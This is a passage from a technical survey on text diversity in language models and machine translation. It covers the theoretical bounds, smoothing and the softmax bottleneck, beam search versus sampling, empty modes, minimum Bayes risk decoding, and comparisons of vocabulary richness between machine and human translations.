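The proof uses the fact that collision probability is the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two independent outputs. The averages for the model and the writers can differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs. The divergence for pairs is twice that for single outputs, so the limit is the square root of the single-output divergence. If that divergence is 0.01 nats for the choice between synonyms, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The model then has between 1.8 and 2.9 effective words, compared with 2.2 for the writers.

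The limit is much less useful for long answers, because the divergence accumulates with every token. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 2 nats, and the limit on the gap is √2, or about 1.41. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so at this rate the theorem places no restriction on the gap for answers of 100 tokens or more. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 over 200 tokens, the divergence could be no more than 0.00005 nats per token.

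Even a small gap can also be large compared with the probability that two human writers produce the same text. In the text with ten synonym choices, that probability is only 0.0003. At a total divergence of 0.01 nats, the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.1, which is more than 300 times larger and far too loose to be useful. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and did not estimate the divergence for the long outputs in their experiments.

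Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a guarantee that depends less on length. They count a human output as poorly covered if the model makes it at least *N* times less probable than it is in the data. They prove that exact likelihood training keeps the share of poorly covered outputs low regardless of length, if some setting of the model could match the data perfectly. Their guarantee for ordinary step-by-step training gets worse with length. When they trained models on a reasoning task with graphs, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the answers, but the share of poorly covered outputs did not.

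Coverage is a weaker property than equal diversity. If *N* is 100, an answer could be 50 times rarer in the model's output than in human writing and still count as covered. The theorem therefore gives some assurance that a trained model can still produce unusual answers, but not that it will produce them as often as people do.

### Tests with known and human targets

Skobelev and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial languages, where they knew the correct probabilities. For each of two languages, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes, 20,000 in all.

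One language had 1,024 tokens, and the models started from random settings that gave nearly even probabilities. The alignment term was negative at every sample size. With the least data, 32,000 sequences, it outweighed variance and squared bias, and the models were too varied. At most larger sizes, those two terms outweighed it, and the models were too repetitive.

The other language had 50,000 tokens, and the researchers first trained the models to favour 32 common ones. Before any training on the language itself, the models' average collision ratio was 5.2, where 1 is the correct level. After training on 500 sequences it was still 4.5, mainly because of variance. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and it never accounted for more than 31 per cent of the excess. So the initial preference for common words was not the main source of repetition, even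 though the researchers had deliberately trained the models to have it.

The comparisons with humans used four small instruction-tuned models. In the survey test, each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and asked the model to choose one of the listed answers. The questions came from the US General Social Survey (GSS, 376 questions), the World Values Survey (WVS, 53) and the American National Election Studies (ANES, 44). The human collision probability was the share of respondent pairs within the same demographic group who gave the same answer. In the programming test, the models wrote 32 Python programs for each problem in CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to contest problems. The researchers compared the programs' structure, ignoring names and formatting.

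The table gives median collision ratios before supervised fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all the available human answers.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
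| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |

In the surveys, about 3,000 examples were enough to bring every median within 10 per cent of the human level. Smaller amounts could make the results worse. Qwen3.5 2B started at the human level on the GSS, rose to a ratio of 2.22 with little data, and then recovered with more. The human figures included people whose answers were used for training, but the ratios were nearly as good (1.03 to 1.08) for respondents held out of both training and validation.

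A collision ratio of 1 does not mean that the answers are right. Before fine-tuning, even the models with about the right variety typically put at least 32 per cent of the probability on the wrong options. Full fine-tuning reduced this to between 6 and 11 per cent across all models and surveys, which is stronger evidence of learning than the collision ratio alone.

The CodeNet results are harder to interpret. The comparison covered only outputs that Python could parse, and before fine-tuning these were 13.5 per cent of Qwen3.5 4B's programs and 43 per cent of Qwen3.5 2B's. The models' programs did not have to be correct, but the human programs had all passed the contest's tests. Some of the apparent excess variety in the Qwen models may therefore come from differing mistakes in their programs.

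These experiments are good evidence that likelihood training can restore human variety when the training data include many human answers to each question. They do not show that ordinary fine-tuning data, which often contain only one answer per prompt, would have the same effect. The starting ratios also do not measure what likelihood training alone produces, because developers had already tuned all four models to follow instructions. If a later training stage has a different objective, as preference tuning does, more data will not necessarily close the gap that stage creates.

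### Why probability ends up in the wrong place

The cross-entropy's heavy penalty for omissions has an indirect cost. Nobody can list in advance every word that might follow a given context, so a model has to keep some probability in reserve for surprises. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution *p* and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution *u*:

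$$q=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)u$$

Suppose λ is 0.95 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. The probability of "start" falls from 0.60 to 0.57, and that of "commence" from 0.15 to 0.14. Each unsuitable word gets a probability of only about one millionth, but together these words form the unreliable tail that Holtzman and colleagues described, and a single word from it can ruin the text that follows. Hewitt and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training data. Once smoothing had introduced a stray word, the model had no counts for the new context, and the rest of the text was nonsense.

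Smoothing by itself makes a model's word choice more varied than that of the people who wrote its training text. Likelihood training keeps rare words possible, but smoothing also gives some probability to so many unsuitable words that developers often have to truncate the distribution. Truncation leads to safe word choice because it removes good words too. In the example, top-p sampling with *p* at 0.8 would keep "start" and "begin", which have a combined probability of 0.81, and discard "commence", which people choose 15 per cent of the time. In general, top-p can discard a word whose probability is nearly 1 − *p*. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so with *p* at 0.95 the model can never continue with "was".

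The mixture is a simplification. It assumes, among other things, that models estimate probabilities better where many words are possible, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as tenuous. *Decoding Game* (2024) adds that it is unclear why multiplying all the surviving probabilities by the same constant should be best after truncation.

Another possible source of error is the output layer. A model summarises the context in a list of *d* numbers and stores another list of *d* numbers for every word. To score a word, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Since *d* is usually in the thousands and the vocabulary is many times larger, the scores cannot all vary independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described this limit using the rank of a table of log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each word. The rank is the number of independent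 patterns needed to build the table. If the table for human text has a rank greater than *d* + 1, the model must be wrong in at least one context.

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) illustrates the problem with "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". If the lists for these words form a parallelogram, so that king minus man equals queen minus woman, then the scores obey the same relation, and

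$$q(\text{king})\,q(\text{woman})=q(\text{queen})\,q(\text{man})$$

Suppose that in some context people write "king" half the time and "woman" half the time. No setting of the context's numbers can reproduce this split. Giving all four words a probability of 0.25 yields the lowest cross-entropy, so half of the probability goes to words that nobody uses there. In this case the bottleneck adds the wrong kind of variety, because omitting "king" or "woman" would raise the cross-entropy more.

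In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proposed that truncation works partly because it hides such errors. They proved that if a model never understates the logarithm of a word's probability by more than δ, it never overstates any word's probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ). A threshold at that level therefore removes every impossible word. But with δ at 0.05, the threshold is also about 0.05, which would remove many words that people do use.

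Finlayson and colleagues then designed a decoding rule that uses the structure of the output layer to identify which words could have a true probability of zero. In a toy model with three words, the rule rejects a word to which the model gives 0.33 and keeps one with 0.17, which no threshold could do. On GPT-2 at restrictive settings, it raised MAUVE by two to three points out of 100 compared with a similar threshold rule. Human judges preferred its texts by only 48 to 47 per cent at one of these settings, and no rule was best for all model sizes. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck causes significant errors, but these small gains suggest that its effect on the finished text is modest.

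Later work suggests that the bottleneck limits what models can represent less than it first seemed to. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most probable next word its correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. It also cites a result by Basri and Jacobs (2026) that extends this to some truncated distributions. These proofs do not settle whether the bottleneck limits diversity, because diversity also depends on the less probable words. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still lists the bottleneck as a partial limitation in practice.

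Godey and Artzi argue that the more serious problem arises during training. The output layer has to pass corrections for the whole vocabulary back through its *d* dimensions, and in five families of models they found that this lost 95 to 99 per cent of the correction signal's magnitude. They also trained eight models with the same internal network but output layers of different widths, from 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest layer needed a sixteenth of the training to reach the final loss of the model with the narrowest.

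They also built an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Their model could represent this language perfectly, and it learned it with small vocabularies but failed with 131,072 symbols. It then switched between symbols instead of repeating the first, so in this experiment the bottleneck produced too much variety.

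## Translation experiments that separate the model from the search

A trained model's distribution can be too varied even when its decoded text is not varied enough. Between 2018 and 2020, three studies of machine translation examined the model and the search separately. Two compared beam search with plain samples, which follow the model distribution exactly, and one compared beam search with an exact search for the model's most probable translation. The systems are now dated, but the experiments are still among the clearest evidence on whether safe word choice comes from likelihood training or from decoding.

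### Word choice at known rates

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, studied an English–French system trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs and an English–German one trained on 4.5 million. The French system was good for its time. Professional translators preferred its output to a human translation in 46 per cent of comparisons and the human translation in 42 per cent. (For German they preferred the human translation 80 per cent of the time.)

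Words occurred about as often in plain samples from the French system as in human translations, except for extremely rare words. Beam search overused common words and underused rarer ones.

The researchers then built a test with a known right answer. They picked ten words of the target language, each with 3,000 to 7,000 occurrences in the training data, and replaced every occurrence with one of two invented variants. The proportions differed between versions of the data. One version might use the first variant 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. They trained a new model on each version and counted the variants in its translations. Plain sampling closely matched the training proportions at every rate, but beam search overused the more common variant.

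The two variants replaced the same word, so only their frequency could favour one over the other. The model had learned the proportions, but the search distorted them. However, the test covers only words with thousands of examples, and a model can get single words right while misjudging whole sentences.

### A distribution that was too wide

Ott and colleagues found that the model's distribution over whole sentences was wider than the human one. They drew 10,000 samples for each source sentence, and the distinct translations among them covered an average of only 24.9 per cent of the model's total probability. Beam search with a width of 200 covered 22.4 per cent with 200 translations.

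People also translate a sentence in many ways, so low coverage is not in itself a fault. The researchers therefore asked ten translators to translate the same 500 sentences, and used BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, to measure how similar two translations of the same sentence were. Two human translations into French scored 44.5 on average, and two samples from the model scored 28.6. For German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2.

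The samples differed more partly because they contained mistakes. The next table, for English–French, shows how many of the ten human translations were the closest match for at least one output, and how close outputs were to their best match on average.

| Method | Outputs per sentence | Human translations matched | Average BLEU with the closest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 65.7 |
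| Beam search, width 200 | 200 | 5.0 | 56.4 |
| Plain sampling | 200 | 7.4 | 39.1 |

With 200 outputs each, sampling covered more of the range of human translations than beam search did, but its average output was much further from any human translation. Both results are consistent with the idea that smoothing leaves a little probability on a vast number of unsuitable texts. Ott and colleagues also suspected, but did not test, that this excess spread makes beam search less varied, because the model divides its probability among near-identical versions of one translation and these fill the beam.

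### Why wider beams made translations worse

Koehn and Knowles (2017) reported in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that widening the beam improves translation quality only up to a certain width, even though wider beams find more probable translations. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, and quality fell at larger widths. Researchers later called this decline the beam search curse.

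Ott and colleagues traced much of the fall to faulty training data. In 1.1 to 2.0 per cent of the training pairs, the supposed translation was mostly a copy of the source sentence. A model trained on such pairs gives a low probability to starting a copy, but after about three copied words each further word is almost certain. If the first three words of a copy have a combined probability of 0.01 and each of the next 20 has a probability of 0.99, the whole copy has a probability of 0.008. A correct translation of the same length, with an average probability of 0.75 per word, has a probability of 0.0013. A narrow beam drops the copy at its first word, but a wide beam keeps it and outputs it because its total probability is higher.

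To check this, the researchers took English–German data without copies and replaced some of the translations with copies of the source. With 1 per cent copies, a beam of 20 scored 3.3 BLEU points lower than it did with a model trained on the clean data. With 10 per cent, every search setting except greedy choice lost more than half its score. On clean data, BLEU rose as the beam widened. On the original data, filtering the training set and discarding copies during the search also largely removed the decline with wider beams.

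The experiment shows that data errors can cause the beam search curse, but not that they are its only cause. It also complicates the idea of a model error, because even a model that fitted the training data perfectly would give a copy the highest probability if no single good translation were as probable in those data as a copy.

### Exact search and the empty translation

Beam search finds only some of a model's most probable texts, so it may miss the mode, the single most probable one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the mode by using the fact that every added word lowers a text's probability. Their method starts with an ordinary beam search. If this yields a translation with a probability of 0.0008, no partial translation whose probability is already below 0.0008 can lead to the mode. The program then extends one partial translation at a time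 until it is complete or its probability drops below this threshold. When the program finds a more probable complete translation, it raises the threshold to that translation's probability. Once there are no partial translations left to extend, the most probable translation found is certain to be the mode.

They applied the method to 2,169 English–German test sentences and a Transformer, the type of network that most language models still use.

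| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The first model's most probable translation, or mode, was empty for more than half the sentences, including almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. Even with a beam of 100, the search missed the mode for 53.6 per cent of sentences, and these search errors kept the system usable. A larger and better Transformer still had an empty mode for 25.8 per cent of the sentences.

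Long sentences are affected most because each added word lowers a translation's probability. Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, and that each word of a good translation has an average probability of 0.7. A good ten-word translation then has a probability of 0.028, far above that of the empty text, but a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.0008, which is below it. For the empty text to remain less probable, its probability would have to fall as fast with length as that of good translations. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, measured the empty text's probability in a Chinese–English system and found that it fell with the length of the source, but too slowly.

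### Length bias

The empty translation is the extreme case of length bias, the tendency of probable translations to be too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still only 30 to 50 per cent as long as the source. They then required translations to be exactly as long as the human ones, using the 48 per cent of test sentences for which the search finished in time. The most probable translations of that length scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search, so searching for the most probable translation did not lower BLEU when the length was right.

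Developers usually correct for length by dividing the logarithm of a translation's probability by its number of words. In the example above, the empty text scores −6.9 for its single end symbol, and the 20-word translation scores −7.1/20, or about −0.36, so the longer text scores higher. With this correction, exact search produced translations of about the right length and 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 that beam search reached without the correction. The correction has no basis in probability theory, and it can't remove copies of the source, because they are as long as a real translation.

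Some researchers blame the bias on local normalisation, the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 at every step rather than only over complete texts. Murray and Chiang argued in 2018 that such a model has to reserve the right amount of probability at the start for all the longer translations that might follow, which is hard to estimate. Eikema and Aziz replied that local normalisation restricts a model only if it must choose words before the whole input is available, as in simultaneous interpreting. An ordinary translation system has the full source sentence at every step. They accept that local normalisation might still influence which solution training reaches.

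### The case against the mode

In their 2020 study, Eikema and Aziz mainly argued that researchers should judge likelihood training by looking at samples from the model. Training fits a whole distribution, and the mode, the most probable translation, is a single point in it. A model whose mode is very short doesn't necessarily underestimate the average length of a translation, just as the average lottery payout is above zero even though the most common payout is zero.

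The experiments used systems trained to translate between English and German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. For each language, 6,000 sentence pairs were held back so that a change of subject matter could not distort the results. Human translations, plain samples and beam search outputs were compared on four features: length, single words, adjacent pairs of words, and ordered pairs of words that need not be adjacent. The samples overlapped a fair amount with the human translations in length, while beam search outputs were usually too short. On nearly all the word statistics, beam search agreed least with the training data, and the samples were mostly close to the human translations.

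The beam search output was also often rare among the model's samples. In 1,000 samples per held-out sentence, it appeared at least once for 54 to 92 per cent of sentences, depending on the language pair. For Sinhala and Nepali test texts from other sources, the figure was only 5 to 8 per cent. The empty translation appeared for 7 to 29 per cent of the held-out sentences, and where it appeared, it made up an average of 1.2 in 1,000 samples.

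These results support the claim that beam search causes much of the shortness and the common vocabulary. They are weaker evidence that the model distribution is sound, because totals can match even when individual sentences are wrong. For example, a model could use a rare word at the right overall rate but in the wrong sentences. Ott and colleagues compared human translations with samples sentence by sentence and did find a mismatch. Samples were also much lower in quality than beam search output. On English–German news, a single sample scored 20.5 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to a human translation that suits single sentences better than BLEU, while beam search scored 34.9.

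### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

If neither the mode nor a random sample makes a good translation, a decoder can use the samples collectively. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the candidate that is most similar, on average, to everything else the model might have written. With *S* samples *y* and a similarity measure *u*, it returns

$$y^*=\arg\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}u\big(y^{(s)},h\big)$$

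where the candidates *h* are usually the samples themselves. No human translation is necessary, because the samples stand in for one.

Suppose a model gives the probabilities below to four translations, and we measure similarity as the share of words two translations have in common. "He started at once" shares three of its four words with "He began at once", two with "He started right away" and none with the empty text. The expected similarity of "He started at once" is therefore 0.24 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.5), or 0.54.

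| Translation | Probability | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| He started at once | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| He began at once | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| He started right away | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Exact search would return the empty text, but minimum Bayes risk decoding returns "He started at once" because the three real translations are similar to one another and the empty text is not similar to any of them.

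Eikema and Aziz tried the rule with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the similarity measure. The table averages scores over both directions of translation. The last column shows the score from using the human translation to pick the best of the 30 samples.

| Language and text | Beam search | One sample | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, held back from training data | 23.1 | 18.6 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
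| German, news | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Sinhala and Nepali, held back | 32.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Sinhala and Nepali, other sources | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The new rule did much better than a single sample in every case, and better than beam search on average for the two languages with little training data. It scored slightly below beam search on texts from other sources translated from Sinhala and Nepali into English. The comparison somewhat favors the new rule, because METEOR was used both to choose the translations and to score them. Even so, the results show that the model distribution contains useful information that the mode does not.

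Minimum Bayes risk decoding adds little variety. It returns one translation per sentence and favours the candidate most like the others, so it passes over unusual wording even when that wording is correct. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) suggests that having more candidates may shift the choice towards "safe, lexically common phrasing". The evidence is indirect. With ten candidates instead of three, the system scored higher on overlap with a reference translation but lower on COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings.

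### Model error or irrelevant statistic

Stahlberg and Byrne called the empty modes evidence of a "massive failure" of neural models to account for the content of the source. Eikema and Aziz held that we can learn almost nothing about the model from an outcome that turns up about once in 1,000 samples. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If translators never leave a sentence blank, a probability of 0.001 for the empty text is an error. But it adds only 0.001 nats to the KL divergence, so removing it would barely improve the training objective. Plain sampling produces the empty text about once in 1,000 attempts, while exact search may return it every time.

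Yoshida and colleagues questioned whether a bad mode has to be a model error. They imagined a sentence with 20 equally good translations, and training data in which a share ε of the examples contains one of ten bad outputs instead. Each bad output then has a probability of ε/10, and each good translation (1 − ε)/20, so the mode is good as long as ε is below one third. This threshold falls as the number of good outputs grows. For the abstract of a scientific paper, they supposed 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, which makes the mode good only if ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion would then be enough to spoil it, even with a perfect model.

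Sampling has the opposite weakness. In another of their examples, every word of a 100-word story has a 10 per cent chance of a spelling mistake. Samples from a perfect model of such stories would average ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 would have none, yet the model's mode would contain no mistakes. Neither sampling nor choosing the mode is therefore right for every kind of noise.

If a model's distribution is good apart from a few bad outputs, then removing those should leave a good output as the most probable one. To test this, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length. Without a length constraint, the Chinese–English system's most probable translation was empty for 57.7 per cent of its test sentences. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, its best four-token translation was "Four people died", and its best 12-token translation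 was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Nearly all such translations were fluent when the length was sufficient. Exact search required too much computation to test lengths beyond 12 tokens. For realistic lengths, they used an approximate search guided by a separate program that predicts the remaining length. Its translations were more probable than those of ordinary beam search with the same length, and scored better on a learned quality measure.

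This is good evidence against the view that highly probable text must be bad, and it agrees with the fixed-length results of Stahlberg and Byrne. But even a fluent mode is a single text made up of the model's most probable choices, so it can't provide variety. In the test with invented word variants, the search exaggerated the majority choice without producing any nonsense.

### Translation with large language models

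Researchers have tested parts of this picture on the language models that now do much machine translation, but they have seldom examined the mode itself. Yoshida and colleagues found the exact modes of three versions of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, for 1,000 general instructions rather than translations. The base model's mode was empty for 70.7 per cent of the instructions, compared with 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on full answers. The fine-tuned versions' empty modes came mostly from open-ended requests, as expected from the argument about the number of good answers.

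Probability was still only weakly linked to quality in specialised translation models in 2025. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) tested a version of Tower, a family of language models built for translation. Beam search with a width of 5 did worse than drawing ten samples and keeping the one that a quality-scoring program rated highest. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters hardly improved the match between probability and human ratings. They then trained the model further, on about 2,000 source sentences per language, to give better translations higher probabilities. Afterwards, beam search did about as well as picking the best of 100 samples. In a human evaluation of 200 English–Chinese translations, the new model scored higher on 106 and lower on 32.

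Developers can therefore train a model so that its most probable translations are also good ones. The result doesn't show that likelihood training failed to model human translation, because an accurate model has to make common wordings more probable than rare ones, even when the rare ones are better.

Beam search still works reasonably well at modest widths. *Salute the Classic* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 for German–English translation and obtained 41.6 BLEU with a beam of 5, against 39.2 with sampling at a temperature of 0.1. The COMET scores were closer, at 83.9 and 83.5. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tried widths from 1 to 7 with the translation system NLLB-200 and found that about half of 124 target languages benefited from the widest. Neither study used the very wide beams that had caused trouble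 in older systems, so it remains unclear whether the beam search curse persists in current translation models. A similar problem does occur outside translation. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, found that beam search guided by the model's own probabilities didn't improve the reasoning of three 7-billion-parameter models at any width. They attribute this to noise in the scores, which makes a search over more candidates more likely to pick one whose score is too high.

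Minimum Bayes risk decoding is now a common way to improve translations from language models. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidates for each of 960 English sentences with Qwen3 and Tower models. Comparing every candidate with every other takes about a million similarity scores per sentence. For the Tower model, 128 candidates were enough for about 60 per cent of sentences to reach 95 per cent of their possible gain, while the rest kept improving with more. Gains tended to be larger where the model was less certain of the next word, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.69. As in 2020, the same measure both selected and graded the translations. When a different measure selected them by scoring each candidate separately, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43.

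## Machine translations compared with human translations

The test with invented variants covered only ten words. To study ordinary vocabulary, researchers have compared machine and human translations of the same texts. Several found fewer different words in the machine translations, which can have three causes. A system may over-use frequent words, as happens with beam search. It may follow the source so closely that it keeps English patterns where a human translator would rephrase. Human translators also tend to write more simply than authors do, so the gap depends on whether the human text is a translation or an original. Linguists call the traces of translation in a text translationese.

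### Vocabulary lost in parliamentary debates

For *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained systems on about 1.5 million sentence pairs per language pair from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates. They compared a phrase-based system, which joins short phrases using translation counts from the training data, with two neural networks, a recurrent one and a Transformer. Each system translated the English side of its own training data and then nearly half a million sentences it had not seen. The scores below are for the French versions of the unseen sentences, with Yule's I multiplied by 10,000.

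| Translation | Yule's I | Different words per 1,000 | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 5.7 | 124 |
| Phrase-based | 21.1 | 4.8 | 114 |
| Recurrent network | 4.5 | 2.2 | 106 |
| Transformer | 6.5 | 2.6 | 119 |

The Transformer's score on Yule's I was 19 per cent of the human translators' score, but its MTLD was only 4 per cent lower than theirs. Yule's I varies roughly with the square of the type-token ratio, and the Transformer's ratio was 46 per cent of the translators', so its smaller vocabulary alone would cut its score to about 21 per cent of theirs. Nearly all of the drop in Yule's I therefore comes from the smaller vocabulary. The MTLD scores were close because the Transformer repeated itself hardly more than the translators did within any one passage.

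The human translation contained about 89,000 different words, and the Transformer never used 60 per cent of them. Almost all of these missing words were rare, and only two had an above-average frequency. The phrase-based system missed 41 per cent of the words in the human translation. A second human translator would also have missed some of the first translator's words, since many rare words in a large collection occur only once or twice, but the study had no second translation to compare.

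Vanmassenhove and her co-authors also looked at how individual words were translated. In the original data, the Spanish translations of "picture" included "imagen", "imágenes", "visión", "foto" and "fotografías". The most frequent was "imagen", which every system used even more often than the translators had, and the least frequent translations disappeared.

The experiment's main weakness is that its neural systems worked with whole words. Most neural systems use subword units, which they can combine into words they have seldom or never seen. Junczys-Dowmunt (2020), in *Is MT really lexically less diverse than human translation?*, objected that without subword units a network can't form new words, transliterate names or copy them. It also has to learn more than 100,000 words, many of them from a handful of examples. The phrase-based system, by contrast, could copy unknown English words into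 its French, and each copied word counted as another distinct word.

The results on the training data were similar, with a Yule's I of 1.2 for the Transformer and 9.3 for the human text. Vanmassenhove and her co-authors argued that a loss of diversity on text the system had already seen must come from the algorithm. But the algorithm includes both the trained model and the decoding rule. Because they examined only finished translations, not plain samples from the model, their results can't separate the effects of the two.

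### The same comparison with subword units

In the 2021 follow-up, *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove and colleagues used subword units in the neural systems and replaced unknown words in the phrase-based output with a marker. They measured only translations of the training data. The table compares Yule's I for the French ones across the two studies.

| Translation | 2019, whole words | 2021, subword units |
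|---|---|---|
| Human | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Phrase-based | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Recurrent network | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Transformer | 1.2 | 3.8 |

Subword units roughly tripled the scores of both neural systems. The phrase-based system lost more than half of its score, which suggests that much of its apparent richness in 2019 came from copied English. The Transformer now scored higher than the phrase-based system, but the human text still scored more than twice as high as either.

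The gap is smaller when words are grouped by frequency. The 1,000 most common French words made up 79.8 per cent of the human text and 82.0 per cent of the Transformer's. Words outside the 2,000 most common made up 13.6 per cent of the human text and 11.8 per cent of the Transformer's, so the Transformer used them about one-seventh less often.

To study synonyms, the researchers counted how often the target text used each translation that a bilingual dictionary lists for each English noun, verb and adjective. In French, the ratio of different listed translations to their total occurrences was 19 per cent lower for the Transformer than for the human text. The average share of the most frequent translation was only about half a per cent higher in relative terms, so this loss, too, was mostly among rarer translations. The measure is rough because dictionary entries mix synonyms with words that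 have different meanings. The Spanish list for "look", for example, includes "buscar" (to look for) and "parecer" (to seem), which are not interchangeable.

Over-use of the majority choice also affects grammar. For each dictionary word, the researchers calculated the entropy of its forms, which is higher when a text uses several forms in similar proportions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the French average was 75.2 for the human text, 73.1 for the Transformer and 69.0 for the phrase-based system. The word for "president" shows what such a fall can involve:

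| Form | Human | Phrase-based | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| président (masculine singular) | 93,774 | 99,367 | 92,946 |
| présidente (feminine singular) | 1,490 | 496 | 617 |

The Transformer used the masculine form 1 per cent less often than the translators did and the feminine form 59 per cent less often. English "president" has no gender, so in a sentence without further clues the masculine form is the safer guess. Vanmassenhove and her co-authors had proposed in 2019 that the preference for frequent forms might underlie the gender bias of translation systems, and these counts fit that idea. The counts don't show how often the English sentence made clear that the president was a woman, in which case the masculine form is a mistake.

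### Translators and authors

The human-written French text in Europarl includes both speeches given in French and French translations of other speeches. Vanmassenhove and her co-authors knew this but did not account for it, since the origin of a text doesn't change how a system works. It can still change the size of the gap between the human and machine text. They cite a 2012 study by Kruger, who found that human translations into English used simpler language than comparable English originals.

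Junczys-Dowmunt examined more than 180 systems from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, covering news texts in 14 translation directions. The human translation had the highest type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) only for English–German. In every other direction at least one system scored higher, and in some most systems did.

WMT's earlier test sets allowed a second comparison. In half of each set from 2015 to 2018, the target side was an original text and the source was its human translation. In these halves of the German–English sets, the original English was clearly more diverse than every system's output in all four years, and he found the same for several other language pairs. In the other halves, where the human target text was a translation, he found no consistent gap and no trend over the years. He noted that the comparison with originals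 may be unfair, because the systems worked from a translated source that had already lost some variety.

Part of the gap on Europarl may therefore be a difference between authors and translators. But Junczys-Dowmunt acknowledged that the WMT result covers only news, and that the competition's human translations may have been poorer than professional work elsewhere. Jon (2024) adds in *Thesis proposal* that news articles seldom call for inventive vocabulary.

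In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) compared translations made by correcting a machine's draft, called post-editing, with ones people wrote from scratch, using three datasets and five translation directions. This comparison controls better for translators' habits, because people finished both sets of texts. The post-edited texts were simpler, more conventional and closer to the source language.

Toral measured simplicity and closeness to the source separately. As *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation* (2021) summarises the results, post-edited texts had a less varied vocabulary and a lower lexical density, which is the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. Their sentence lengths and sequences of parts of speech were also closer to those of the source. Human correction did not remove either trait, probably because a common word or an English-looking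 sentence is often correct, so a post-editor looking for mistakes has no reason to change it. Junczys-Dowmunt objected that only the Chinese–English systems in Toral's data were close to the best of the time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger systems.

### Variety that comes from mistakes

A bad translation can have a rich vocabulary. One Lithuanian–English system in Junczys-Dowmunt's data produced a lot of Gujarati, which made its output look diverse. He therefore masked words copied from the source and, for translations into English, very rare strings of letters. For Lithuanian–English, the MTLD scores before and after this cleaning correlated at −0.39, so the cleaning partly reversed the ranking of the systems. For Chinese–English, where the systems were stronger, the correlation was 0.99. Even after cleaning, diversity correlated only weakly with human ratings of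 quality (0.12 for the type-token ratio and 0.21 for MTLD).

In *Lexical Diversity in Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, Brglez and Vintar (2022) found the same problem in complete books. They compared published Slovene translations of a printer manual, a cookbook and a novel with the output of three systems.

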